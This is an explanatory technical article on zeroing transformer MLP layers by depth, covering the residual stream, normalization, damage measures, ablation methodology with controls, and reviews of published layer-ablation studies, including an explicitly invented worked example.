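# Zeroing MLP Layers by Depth: What It Shows About Importance, and Why Activation Size Is a Poor Guide

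## How an MLP layer contributes to a transformer's prediction

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a stack of two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks, work on one position at a time. Each MLP layer computes a vector from the running total at that position and adds the vector to that total.

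These vectors differ a good deal in length. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured them in 16 models and found that they grow toward the final layers, which they take as a sign that later layers contribute more. An MLP layer that adds a vector of length 50 moves the running total further than one that adds a vector of length 2, but the model's predictions may not depend on it more. To test how much predictions depend on a layer, researchers replace its output with zeros and measure how much worse the model predicts. Interpreting the result requires knowing where the vector goes after the MLP layer adds it and how "worse" is measured.

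### One token through one block

In the text "The cat sat on the", the model's processing of the last token starts with an embedding, a vector it looks up for that token. The smallest model that Ikeda, Yano and colleagues trained for *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) has the same design as Meta's Llama, with 12 layers, 285 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in each embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. In the now standard view, which comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream is just the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it.

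A block consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Write x for the stream as it enters the block. In a sequential pre-norm block, the Llama design, the update runs:

```
a = Attn(Norm(x))       attention output
y = x + a
m = MLP(Norm(y))        MLP output
z = y + m               stream passed to the next block
```

The attention layer brings in information from "cat" and "sat", and the block adds it to the residual stream at "the". The MLP layer then works on a vector that already contains that information.

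Norm stands for normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. Models use one of two versions:

```
LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b
RMSNorm(x)   = g ⊙ x / (root mean square of x)
```

Here g and b are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor.) A pre-norm block rescales only the copy of the stream that goes into the layer, so the stream itself keeps its size. Doubling the whole stream does not change the next layer's input, so the effect of an addition depends on its size relative to the stream. A vector of length 2 shifts a stream of length 10 about as much as a vector of length 20 shifts a stream of length 100. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked a pre-norm model of 1.5 billion parameters over its first 6.3 billion training tokens.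 They report that the stream's variance grew linearly with depth before training, and that this growth became exponential during training.

After twelve blocks the stream at the last "the" is

```
final stream = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂
```

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this sum in its general form and call it central to the field because it splits the computation into one contribution per component. These contributions aren't independent, though. The model computed m₅ from a stream that already held m₁ to m₄, so removing m₃ can change everything from a₄ onward.

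What remains is the readout. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it, the model normalizes the final stream, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one score (a logit) per token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which turns them into probabilities:

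```
probabilities = softmax(U · Norm(final stream))
```

### Inside the MLP layer

The classic MLP layer has three steps. With v for the normalized stream:

```
u = σ(W_up · v + b_up)          up-projection, then nonlinearity
m = W_down · u + b_down         down-projection
```

The up-projection widens the vector, typically to four times the width of the stream according to Elhage and colleagues, but the small Llama-style model above widens it 3.5 times, from 1,280 coordinates to 4,480. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each coordinate separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinearity, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could only compute a linear map. The down-projection returns the result to the width of the stream so that the block can add it.

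Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, which Ikeda and colleagues write as W_down(Swish(W_gate·v) ⊙ W_up·v), where Swish(t) is t times the sigmoid of t. Two projections widen the vector v, and one of them, after passing through Swish, multiplies the other elementwise. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 keep many MLPs, called experts, in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for every token. The output is a sum over the chosen experts, so "the MLP layer" does not apply the same function to every token.

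The vectors u and m are easy to confuse because people call the entries of both "activations". The entries of u are the hidden neuron activations, 4,480 of them in the small model. The vector m is the MLP output, with 1,280 entries, and only m enters the stream. The down-projection matrix maps u to m. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes column j of this matrix as the vector that neuron j writes into the stream, so m is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the bias if there is one. The sizes of u and m can therefore differ widely. For example, two neurons with activations of 100 and opposite columns cancel and add nothing, while a single neuron with an activation of 3 and a column of length 2 adds a vector of length 6.

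Papers sometimes use "activation" for different quantities. Kim and colleagues use "massive activations" for a stream that grows with depth, and a few pages later for a very large hidden vector u. When the question is which layer matters, activation magnitude means the size of the output m, usually its Euclidean norm. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so it can make sense to study a single entry of u. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes in that way, so the meaningful directions there may lie anywhere.

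### Blocks with a different layout

Not every model follows the four lines above. In a parallel block both layers start from the same stream:

```
z = x + Attn(Norm₁(x)) + MLP(Norm₂(x))
```

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open 20-billion-parameter model, gives efficiency as the main reason for using parallel blocks, citing a 15% gain in throughput in an earlier codebase. The developers meant the attention and MLP layers to share one normalization, but they noticed that the model had two only when it was too late to restart training, and they found no difference in small experiments. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of research models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, adopted parallel blocks for the same reason. In these models, an MLP layer can't use the output of the attention layer in the same block, which reaches an MLP only in the next block. Papers disagree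 about the design of at least one popular test model. Lad and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi models as sequential, while *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, treats Phi-2 as parallel.

Other models normalize the MLP's result a second time before adding it:

```
m = Norm_out(MLP(Norm_in(y)))
```

Kim and colleagues named this layout Peri-LN. Google's Gemma models adopted it after the first generation, which normalized only inputs according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as users, although *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* classifies OLMo 2 separately, as "post-norm". In a Peri-LN model, the MLP output is the vector after the second normalization, because that vector is added to the stream. Its length therefore depends mostly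 on that normalization's learned gain g. Making the raw result ten times longer would not change the vector the block adds. The stream's variance also grows more slowly, by a roughly constant amount per layer. Gemma 4 keeps both normalizations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that it also has a scalar scale at each block to keep activations within the range of 16-bit numbers.

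Not all transformers use a plain sum of layer outputs. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition, which rescaled earlier contributions. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works with a recent design that replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs, so each layer can draw more heavily on some than on others.

### The direct path and the indirect path

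Once an MLP layer has added m to the stream, the vector can affect the prediction in two ways. It can stay in the stream until the end and go through the readout. That is the direct path. If s is the number by which the final normalization divides the stream, the direct contribution to the logits is

```
U · (g ⊙ m) / s
```

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of m first. A long vector can have very little direct effect on the prediction. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a vector that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, however long it is. The divisor s is computed from the whole stream, including m, so removing a very long m will usually lower s and increase the direct contribution of every other layer. Barez and colleagues treat s as fixed for a given input, which is fair as long as nobody intervenes.

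The same calculation works for a single neuron, with its column of the down-projection in place of m. Lad and colleagues used it to find neurons they call prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the models, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In the first half of a model, therefore, few neurons appear to promote a particular token through their direct path to the logits.

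Earlier outputs matter mostly because later layers read them. This indirect influence travels along many paths, through every combination of later attention and MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the strength of a single link as a "virtual weight", the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. It gives the extent to which the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. A later layer may also erase what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean that these neurons delete what they read.

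Through attention, an MLP layer's output can indirectly affect predictions at later positions in the text. The MLP output at "cat" directly affects only the prediction of the token after "cat", but a later attention layer can carry it to the position where the model predicts what follows "on the". The last MLP layer's output can only affect the prediction at its own position directly, because only the readout follows it.

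*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* isolates an indirect effect. It identifies a direction in the stream that separates true from false statements, then splits the MLP output at one block into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. Removing the perpendicular part can't change the reading along the direction at that block, but it made true and false statements harder to tell apart further downstream in three models. The AUC (the chance that a true statement scores above a false one) fell by 0.021 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.030 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.033 in OLMo-2-1B. Later blocks must have turned the perpendicular part into something that helped separate the statements. The drops are small compared with the study's estimated sampling error of about 0.022 for one such score, and three other models showed no loss, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism more than it measures its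 size.

### Measuring how much worse a prediction gets

Four measures of damage come up repeatedly. A toy example is enough to compute all of them. Its true text is "The cat sat on the mat and", and its vocabulary has three plausible tokens at each position.

| Text so far | Next token | Intact model | One MLP layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the | mat (true) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | sofa | 0.30 | 0.50 |
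| | floor | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The cat sat on the mat | and (true) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| | while | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| | until | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(probability of the true token). It is (0.693 + 0.223)/2 = 0.458 for the intact model and (1.386 + 0.693)/2 = 1.040 after zeroing the MLP layer, a rise of 0.58. Some papers call this quantity negative log-likelihood and compute it over selected tokens only. For example, *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) scores Gemma 4 on the answers to questions about CT scans and excludes the question text.

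Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and here it rises from 1.58 to 2.83. You can think of it as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A rise of 0.58 in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.79, whatever the starting value.

KL divergence compares the intact model's distribution, p, with the altered model's, q, regardless of which token is correct. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. The first position gives 0.149 and the second 0.193, an average of 0.17. Swapping p and q gives 0.18 instead, and papers don't always specify which order they used.

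Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both versions of the model rank the same token first. Here it is 50%, because "sofa" replaces "mat" as the top token at one position, while "and" stays on top at the other. The KL divergence is larger at the position where the top token stays the same.

The measures can also disagree. If the text had continued with "sofa", the loss at the first position would have dropped from 1.20 to 0.69, while KL divergence and top-1 agreement would have shown the same disturbance as before. Such chance improvements mostly average out over a large sample of text. But the loss increase can still be near zero when many predictions have changed, some for the better and some for the worse, and only comparing the predictions with the intact model's will show those changes.

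## How to zero MLP outputs by depth zone

The toy example above zeroed one MLP layer. A zone ablation zeroes every MLP layer in a depth zone, which is a run of consecutive layers treated as one unit, such as the first third of the model. In each of these layers, the experimenter replaces the MLP output m with the zero vector, so a sequential block passes on y, the stream after attention, instead of y + m. Attention still runs in the zone. All later layers compute their outputs from the changed stream, so the damage includes the loss of whatever those layers would have done with the missing vectors.

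```
m_ℓ ← 0    for every layer ℓ in zone Z, at every token position
D(Z) = loss with Z zeroed − loss of the intact model
```

A positive D(Z) means that the model predicts worse without these outputs. KL divergence or top-1 agreement can take the place of loss.

A convenient tool is a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen module finishes and can replace the module's output. In PyTorch-style pseudocode:

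```
def zero_output(module, inputs, output):
    return zeros_like(output)        # replaces the MLP output

intact = loss_per_document(model, documents)

hooks = [model.layers[i].mlp.register_forward_hook(zero_output)
         for i in zone]
zeroed = loss_per_document(model, documents)
for h in hooks:
    h.remove()                       # restores the model

damage = mean(zeroed - intact)
```

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used hooks of this kind on small hybrid models, which combine attention with less compute-intensive ways of moving information between tokens. The hooks don't change the weights, so one copy of the model can go through dozens of ablations. A hook on the wrong module still produces a plausible-looking number, so it helps to check that the stream after a hooked MLP equals the stream before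 it.

### Similar interventions that remove more or less

Several other interventions go by nearly the same name. With the classic MLP layer from the previous section, what the layer still adds to the stream depends on where the zeros go:

| Set to zero | What the MLP layer still adds |
|---|---|
| The output m | Nothing |
| All hidden activations u | b_down |
| The matrix W_down | b_down |
| The matrix W_up | W_down · σ(b_up) + b_down |
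| Some hidden neurons | The other neurons' columns, plus b_down |
| The whole block | Nothing, and attention adds nothing either |

If the output bias is left in place, the MLP still adds the same vector at every token. That vector carries no information about the text, but the experiment then replaces the MLP's output with an arbitrary constant instead of zero. Getting a true zero by changing the weights therefore requires zeroing the output bias too. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) sets both W_down and b_down to zero at the start of training, so the MLP adds nothing for any input and the block reduces to attention alone. The gated layers in the Llama design have no biases, so zeroing m, u or W_down has the same effect there.

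Deleting the whole block is a much larger intervention than zeroing its MLP output. Lad and colleagues use "zero ablation" to mean removing a block's attention, MLP and normalization together, so their results don't isolate the MLP. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, zeroed MLP and attention outputs separately in a 36-layer vision-language model and in a version of it trained to control robots. They didn't zero both together because the affected layers would then pass the residual stream on unchanged, and the experiment would only repeat a reading from an earlier layer.

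Borobia and colleagues had to use both kinds of removal. In Qwen3.5-0.8B they skipped whole layers, which also removed the MLPs. In Falcon-H1-0.5B they zeroed only the attention path or its alternative and left the MLPs in place. They warn against comparing effect sizes across the two models.

### Models that normalize the MLP output

In a Peri-LN model such as Gemma, the block adds Norm_out(MLP(…)) to the residual stream, so the safe place to apply the zero is after Norm_out. Applying it before Norm_out would also work with RMSNorm, because the gain g multiplies zero, but LayerNorm would turn the zero into its bias b. The position matters more for other replacement values, because Norm_out would rescale them.

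In the original transformer, which normalizes the stream itself, the experimenter zeroes m and keeps the normalization, so the block passes on Norm(y). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, does this to the attention and MLP outputs of all layers after a chosen one, and recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the altered stream. It also zeroes the biases of those normalizations to stay close to a standard method for reading a prediction from a middle layer. An experimenter measuring damage should probably keep the biases, since they belong to the normalization, not the MLP.

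### Where one zone ends and the next begins

The simplest choice is to divide the layers into equal thirds, as Borobia and colleagues did with Falcon's 36 blocks, 12 to a zone. The boundaries are arbitrary. If a single layer near a boundary causes most of a zone's damage, moving the boundary past that layer counts that damage toward the neighboring zone instead.

Narrower windows locate the damage more precisely. Hackett and colleagues divided their model's 36 layers into twelve non-overlapping windows of three layers each. A sliding window moves one layer at a time, so a window of eight layers has 17 positions in a 24-layer model. Neighboring windows share seven of their eight layers, so the 17 measurements are not independent, which is partly why the resulting curve is smooth.

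Zone boundaries can also be based on the model's behavior. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases with boundaries at about 20% and 85% of depth, which gives zones of roughly 5, 15 and 4 layers in a 24-layer model. The middle phase begins when massive activations appear. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, usually at the first token. In some models the first phase lasts only one layer, so the percentages don't apply to every model. Lad and colleagues propose four stages and call the boundaries approximate. They identify the first stage partly by its catastrophic sensitivity to deletion, so using that stage as a zone and then reporting high damage there would be circular.

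### Which tokens to zero

The default is to zero MLP outputs at every position, which can hide where the damage comes from. Lee zeroed the MLP outputs of layers 19–21 in the 48-layer Gemma 4 12B, on prompts in which the great majority of tokens came from CT images. The loss on the answers was 0.653 before zeroing. Zeroing at only the image tokens raised it by 0.044, at only the text tokens by 0.678, and at all tokens by 0.696. The all-token test alone would show that these MLPs matter on this task, but not that they matter almost entirely at the text tokens.

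*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) groups about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many of seven particular neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer agree, then zeroes that layer's whole output for one group at a time. Perplexity rises by 10.1% for tokens where all seven agree and by 43.3% where none do. Each group's effect can be measured separately only because this is the last MLP layer. In an earlier zone, zeroing the output for one group would also change the predictions at later tokens in other groups.

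Whether to zero the MLP output at the first token is a separate choice, because many attention heads use that token as an attention sink, placing most of their weight on it regardless of the text. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues zeroed the first layer's MLP output at the first token only. Normally 85–100% of heads use that token as a sink. After the intervention none did, at any depth, and the token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others instead of growing a hundred times longer. They measured attention and vector lengths, not loss. Zeroing an early zone that includes the first token may therefore disrupt attention throughout the model, and the resulting damage would combine that disruption with the loss of what the MLPs do at ordinary tokens.

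It makes sense to run the ablation twice, once with the first token included and once with it exempt. The exemption should apply in every layer of the zone, because the massive activation builds up in more than one step in models such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. When long documents are cut into chunks, every chunk has its own first token, so chunk length also affects the result.

### Text and measure

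Lad and colleagues used a million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Lee used 80 answers about liver lesions and cautions that the result doesn't show that these MLPs are unused in general. A zone that seems dispensable on one narrow task may be essential for processing code or French.

Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure for large ablations because it can't rank two zones once removing either one reduces the model to guessing. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Borobia and colleagues removed either the 18 layers with linear attention (a variant that needs less compute) or the 6 with full attention. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.202 and 0.210, both close to guessing. Perplexity rose from 7.6 in the intact model to 268,337 without the linear-attention layers and 625 without the full-attention layers.

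Some studies measure something other than the model's own predictions. Hackett and colleagues trained a separate probe on the final layer to read distances in an image. In the robot-control model, zeroing the MLP outputs of the last three layers improved the probe's accuracy from 0.506 to 0.584, but they don't claim that the robot would act any better.

### Controls

**One layer at a time.** Zeroing single layers in turn shows whether a zone's damage is spread across its layers or comes from one of them. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (*PRAGWORLD*, 2025) ran such a sweep on models answering yes-or-no questions about conversations. They call a layer useful if zeroing its MLP lowers accuracy, and harmful if zeroing it raises accuracy. In Phi-3.5-mini, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. One extra right answer is enough to label a layer harmful,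 so the rule doesn't allow for chance. Single-layer results also don't add up to the result for the whole zone. In Lee's experiment, at image tokens, zeroing the MLPs in layers 19, 20 and 21 separately changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002, but zeroing all three together changed it by +0.044.

Zeroing any eight MLPs will hurt the model, so the damage from zeroing a zone of eight should be compared with the damage from zeroing eight chosen at random across the model's depth. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a network where some MLP neurons compute logical operations. The damage from zeroing those neurons in all layers grew during training, but the damage from zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary neurons grew almost as steeply, from 1.11 to 4.63 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so most of the growth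 did not reflect a growing reliance on logic.

Random sets can also mislead if there are few of them. Borobia and colleagues removed the 6 full-attention layers of their Qwen model and got a perplexity of 625. Removing 6 random layers gave a mean perplexity of 41,154 over five draws. They took this as a sign that targeted removal can do less harm than random removal, but urged caution about the variance. Their conclusion depends on one draw, which included layer 0 and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is lower than 625. Layer 0 isn't a full-attention layer, so the targeted removal could never have included it. Reporting every draw, and separating those with layer 0 from those without, avoids this problem.

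**Attention in the same zone.** If zeroing attention outputs in the same layers does as much damage as zeroing MLP outputs, those layers may be sensitive in general, and the result is little evidence about MLPs in particular. Hackett and colleagues ran this control in every window. In the last three layers of the robot-control model, zeroing attention improved the probe by 0.031, while zeroing the MLPs improved it by 0.078.

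Tokens from one document share a topic and style, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over documents. The experimenter computes the damage for each document, resamples the documents with replacement, and averages the damage over the new sample. After repeating the resampling and averaging perhaps 1,000 times (the number Borobia and colleagues used for their benchmark scores), the experimenter takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. To compare two zones, the experimenter applies the same procedure to the difference between their damages in each document.

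It also helps to count how many documents get worse. Lee's rise of 0.044 for image tokens came with 49 of 80 answers getting worse, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. For text tokens, all 80 got worse. Neither method measures variation between training runs, because that would require several trained models.

### A 24-layer example

The losses in this example are invented. A model has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and a loss of 2.80 on 200 documents. The experimenter zeroes the MLP outputs in each third of the layers, then runs the attention control.

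| Zone | Loss, MLPs zeroed | Damage | Perplexity multiplied by | Damage, attention zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–7) | 7.30 | 4.50 | 90 | 3.10 |
| Middle (8–15) | 3.60 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.90 |
| Late (16–23) | 4.00 | 1.20 | 3.3 | 0.50 |

The early zone seems to matter most by a wide margin. The late zone comes next, and the bootstrap interval for its lead over the middle zone is 0.33 to 0.47, so the order of the two isn't due to chance in which text was sampled. The attention column also shows that the middle layers depend more on attention than on MLPs, while the late layers show the reverse.

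The other controls show that the early third matters most because it contains layer 0, whose MLP is indispensable. In the single-layer sweep, zeroing layer 0 does 3.40 of damage, and zeroing any other layer does no more than 0.15. Of ten random sets of eight MLPs, the three that include layer 0 do between 3.6 and 5.1 of damage, and the other seven do between 0.7 and 1.6. Zeroing only layers 1–7 does 0.90 of damage, so those seven MLPs are about as important as any others.

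Now suppose the experimenter uses the 20% and 85% boundaries instead, on the same invented model.

| Zone | MLPs removed | Total damage | Average per MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–4) | 5 | 4.20 | 0.84 |
| Middle (5–19) | 15 | 2.40 | 0.16 |
| Late (20–23) | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The middle zone now does three times as much total damage as the late zone, but the late zone does slightly more damage per MLP on average. The total measures the damage from losing the whole zone, so it tends to be larger for a zone of 15 layers. The average is closer to what someone choosing layers to prune wants to know. But because damage doesn't add up across layers, the average doesn't show how much damage removing a typical layer on its own would do, so it can't replace the single-layer sweep. When zones differ in size, the results should include both columns, and ideally random sets of 5, 15 and 4 MLPs as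 well.

### The question the damage answers

D(Z) measures how well one trained model predicts one body of text with certain MLP outputs missing. It doesn't measure whether a model trained without those MLPs could do as well. To test that, Ikeda and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch with no MLPs in some layers and wider MLPs in the rest, keeping the number of parameters the same. In one of their 24-layer models, the first four and last four layers had no MLP. They report that, across their model sizes, concentrating the MLPs in the middle 70% of layers consistently beat the standard design on multiple tasks. So even very high damage in the early layers would show that this model relies on the MLPs it was trained with, not that a language model needs MLPs there. Borobia and colleagues likewise describe their own ablations as estimates of sensitivity to removal, not of the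 best a retrained model could achieve.

Damage also doesn't show what the MLPs compute. The damage from zeroing the invented late zone is 1.20 whether its MLPs recall facts, correct the grammar or only keep the residual stream at a size the readout can handle. Vashistha and colleagues attribute their harmful layers to spurious signals or shortcuts, but a rise in accuracy alone can't establish that.

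Low damage has the same limitation. In Lee's model, the image-token MLPs of layers 19–21 were nearly dispensable for prediction, much like other layers at middle depth. During fine-tuning, however, the gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) became unstable as they passed back through these MLPs. Blocking the gradients there during training lowered the final loss from 0.336 to 0.296.

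## What zeroing shows about early, middle and late layers

Few experiments zero only the MLP outputs of a few neighboring layers at a time. Lee comes closest, having zeroed layers 19–21 and seven other three-layer windows in Gemma 4 12B. Better-known studies removed whole layers or attention, or altered the weights, so their results by depth are only indirect evidence about MLPs.

### Three-layer windows in Gemma 4

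These results all concern the same 80 answers about liver lesions, on which the intact model's loss was 0.653.

| Tokens | Layers with MLP outputs zeroed | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4–6 | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 10–12 | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
| Image | 13–15 | +0.011 | 38 of 80 |
| Image | 16–18 | +0.026 | 41 of 80 |
| Image | 19–21 | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
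| Image | 22–24 | +0.040 | 43 of 80 |
| Image | 28–30 | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Image | 40–42 | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |
| Text | 19–21 | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| All | 19–21 | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |

Zeroing the MLPs at image tokens does a lot of damage near the start and near the end, and close to none through the middle. In the four windows from layer 13 to layer 24, about as many answers improved as got worse. Zeroing layers 28–30 lowered the loss, and a split as uneven as 23 of 80 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. So those MLPs affect the answers, and the model does slightly better on this task without them.

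Zeroing the MLPs in layers 19–21 does little damage at image tokens, but at text tokens it does more damage than zeroing those in layers 4–6 does at image tokens. This is probably because the model predicts the answer at text positions, where a missing MLP output can change the prediction directly. A missing output at an image token matters only if a later attention layer would have carried its effect to the answer. By layer 19, attention may already have collected most of the image information needed for the answer.

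Lee zeroed text tokens only in this window, so the table can't show whether the other middle layers are equally sensitive to it. The table also omits half of the 48 layers, including the first four and the last five. The damage from zeroing layers 4–6 may be partly specific to this model. It has no separate vision encoder and takes image patches directly, so its early layers probably do work that an encoder does in other models. These results also cover only one task and a model not yet fine-tuned for it. Fine-tuning later cut the loss roughly in half, and the tuned model may depend on different layers.

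### Deleting whole layers

The best-known depth profile comes from Lad and colleagues, who tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one whole layer at a time, both attention and MLP, and also tried swapping neighboring layers. Across both interventions, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining, though a drop to 72% is still a substantial change in behavior.

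The range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the predictions of GPT-2 models mostly stayed the same. Deleting middle layers did little harm, and swapping them did even less. Results on three benchmarks followed much the same pattern.

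Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Its input at each position comes from the current token alone, and its output is the first version of the stream that later layers can use. For the model as a whole, they propose four stages, most of which rest on evidence other than deletion:

- **Detokenization.** Early layers join pieces of words and names. Attention there concentrates on nearby tokens, and in Pythia 2.8B one head in layer 2 links the last piece of a long word to its first piece.
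- **Feature engineering.** The model builds up features such as word meaning. A simple classifier trained on the stream can tell whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and it does so most accurately in the middle layers. Applying the final readout to the stream there still gives an uncertain prediction.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, that early readout moves steadily toward the final prediction. Prediction neurons become more common and peak at about 85% of depth.
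- **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. Running blocks of later layers twice makes the model's predictions more confident.

Deleting the first layer harms performance much more than deleting a later one. Deletion doesn't distinguish the second stage from the third, because removing a layer from either does little harm. Lad and colleagues suggest that later layers may make up for the missing one.

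Deleting a whole layer also doesn't show whether the damage comes from the MLP or from attention. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed the two separately in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one early MLP (layer 1 in Qwen, layer 2 in Llama) caused complete failure, while removing attention in the same layer did less harm. This is the most direct evidence that some early layers are fragile because of their MLPs, although it comes from two models of similar size.

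### Early attention can be just as fragile

Damage from zeroing early layers isn't specific to MLPs. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, every block runs attention alongside a state-space path, a recurrent mechanism that moves information between tokens with less compute than attention. Borobia and colleagues zeroed one path or the other in each third of the model and left every MLP running. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) and GSM8K (school math problems).

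| Zeroed path | Third | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.568 | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.400 |
| State-space | Early | 0.255 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.020 |
| State-space | Middle | 0.454 | 0.592 | 0.457 | 0.280 |
| State-space | Late | 0.538 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.160 |
| Attention | Early | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.040 |
| Attention | Middle | 0.441 | 0.555 | 0.412 | 0.000 |
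| Attention | Late | 0.553 | 0.659 | 0.492 | 0.260 |

On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the early third of layers is by far the most sensitive to zeroing for both paths, and the late third is the least sensitive. The attention control is meant to detect this kind of general sensitivity.

The order differs on the other two benchmarks. Zeroing attention in the middle third lowers the HellaSwag score more than zeroing it in the early third, and it reduces the GSM8K score to zero. The state-space path seems to matter more for GSM8K in the late third than in the middle third, but those scores come from only 50 problems, with 8 correct answers when the late third is zeroed and 14 when the middle third is.

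### One MLP at a time in Phi-3.5-mini

Vashistha and colleagues zeroed only MLP outputs, and their results don't show fragile first and last layers with a robust middle. In Phi-3.5-mini, layer 0 isn't among the layers they call useful, and they class the last layer, 31, as harmful.

The accuracy measure may explain part of this. The model answers yes or no, and on the hand-written conversations the intact model got 66% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" right and 86% of those whose answer was "no". Zeroing an MLP could raise accuracy there just by making the model answer "yes" more often. On the synthetic conversations the intact model already favored "yes" (91% and 70%), so the same shift would lower accuracy.

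The profile also changed with the type of question and with training. The benchmark makes small edits to conversations, such as changing "and" to "or" or swapping the names of two objects. The harmful layers affected the and/or edits most and the swaps least. After fine-tuning on the synthetic conversations, zeroing early MLPs affected the and/or edits less, and zeroing final-layer MLPs lowered accuracy on both types.

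### A layer profile that removes nothing

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, gives a damage score for each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M. The profile looks very different from the others, with a peak at layer 11, about a third of the way through, where perplexity rose by 63,419%. No layer from 12 to 22 raised it by more than 28%.

Wietrzykowski's ablation replaces all the weights in a layer, both attention and MLP, with the average of the weights in the layers before and after it, rather than removing the layer. The order of neurons within an MLP is arbitrary, so averaging neuron 5 of layer 10 with neuron 5 of layer 12 mixes two unrelated neurons. The altered layer still adds a vector to the stream, probably the wrong one. A high score could therefore mean that the model needs the original layer, or that the averaged layer's output disrupts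 later computation. The perplexities also come from only ten sentences, so a fall of 0.6% at layer 17 is weak evidence for what Wietrzykowski calls an "anti-layer", one that makes the model worse.

Layers 0 and 29 have scores of exactly 0.0%, and the paper labels them redundant. Each has only one neighbor, so the averaging formula doesn't apply, and the zeros probably mean that these layers weren't tested. Adding random noise to the weights of layer 29 raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, which would be unlikely if the layer were redundant.

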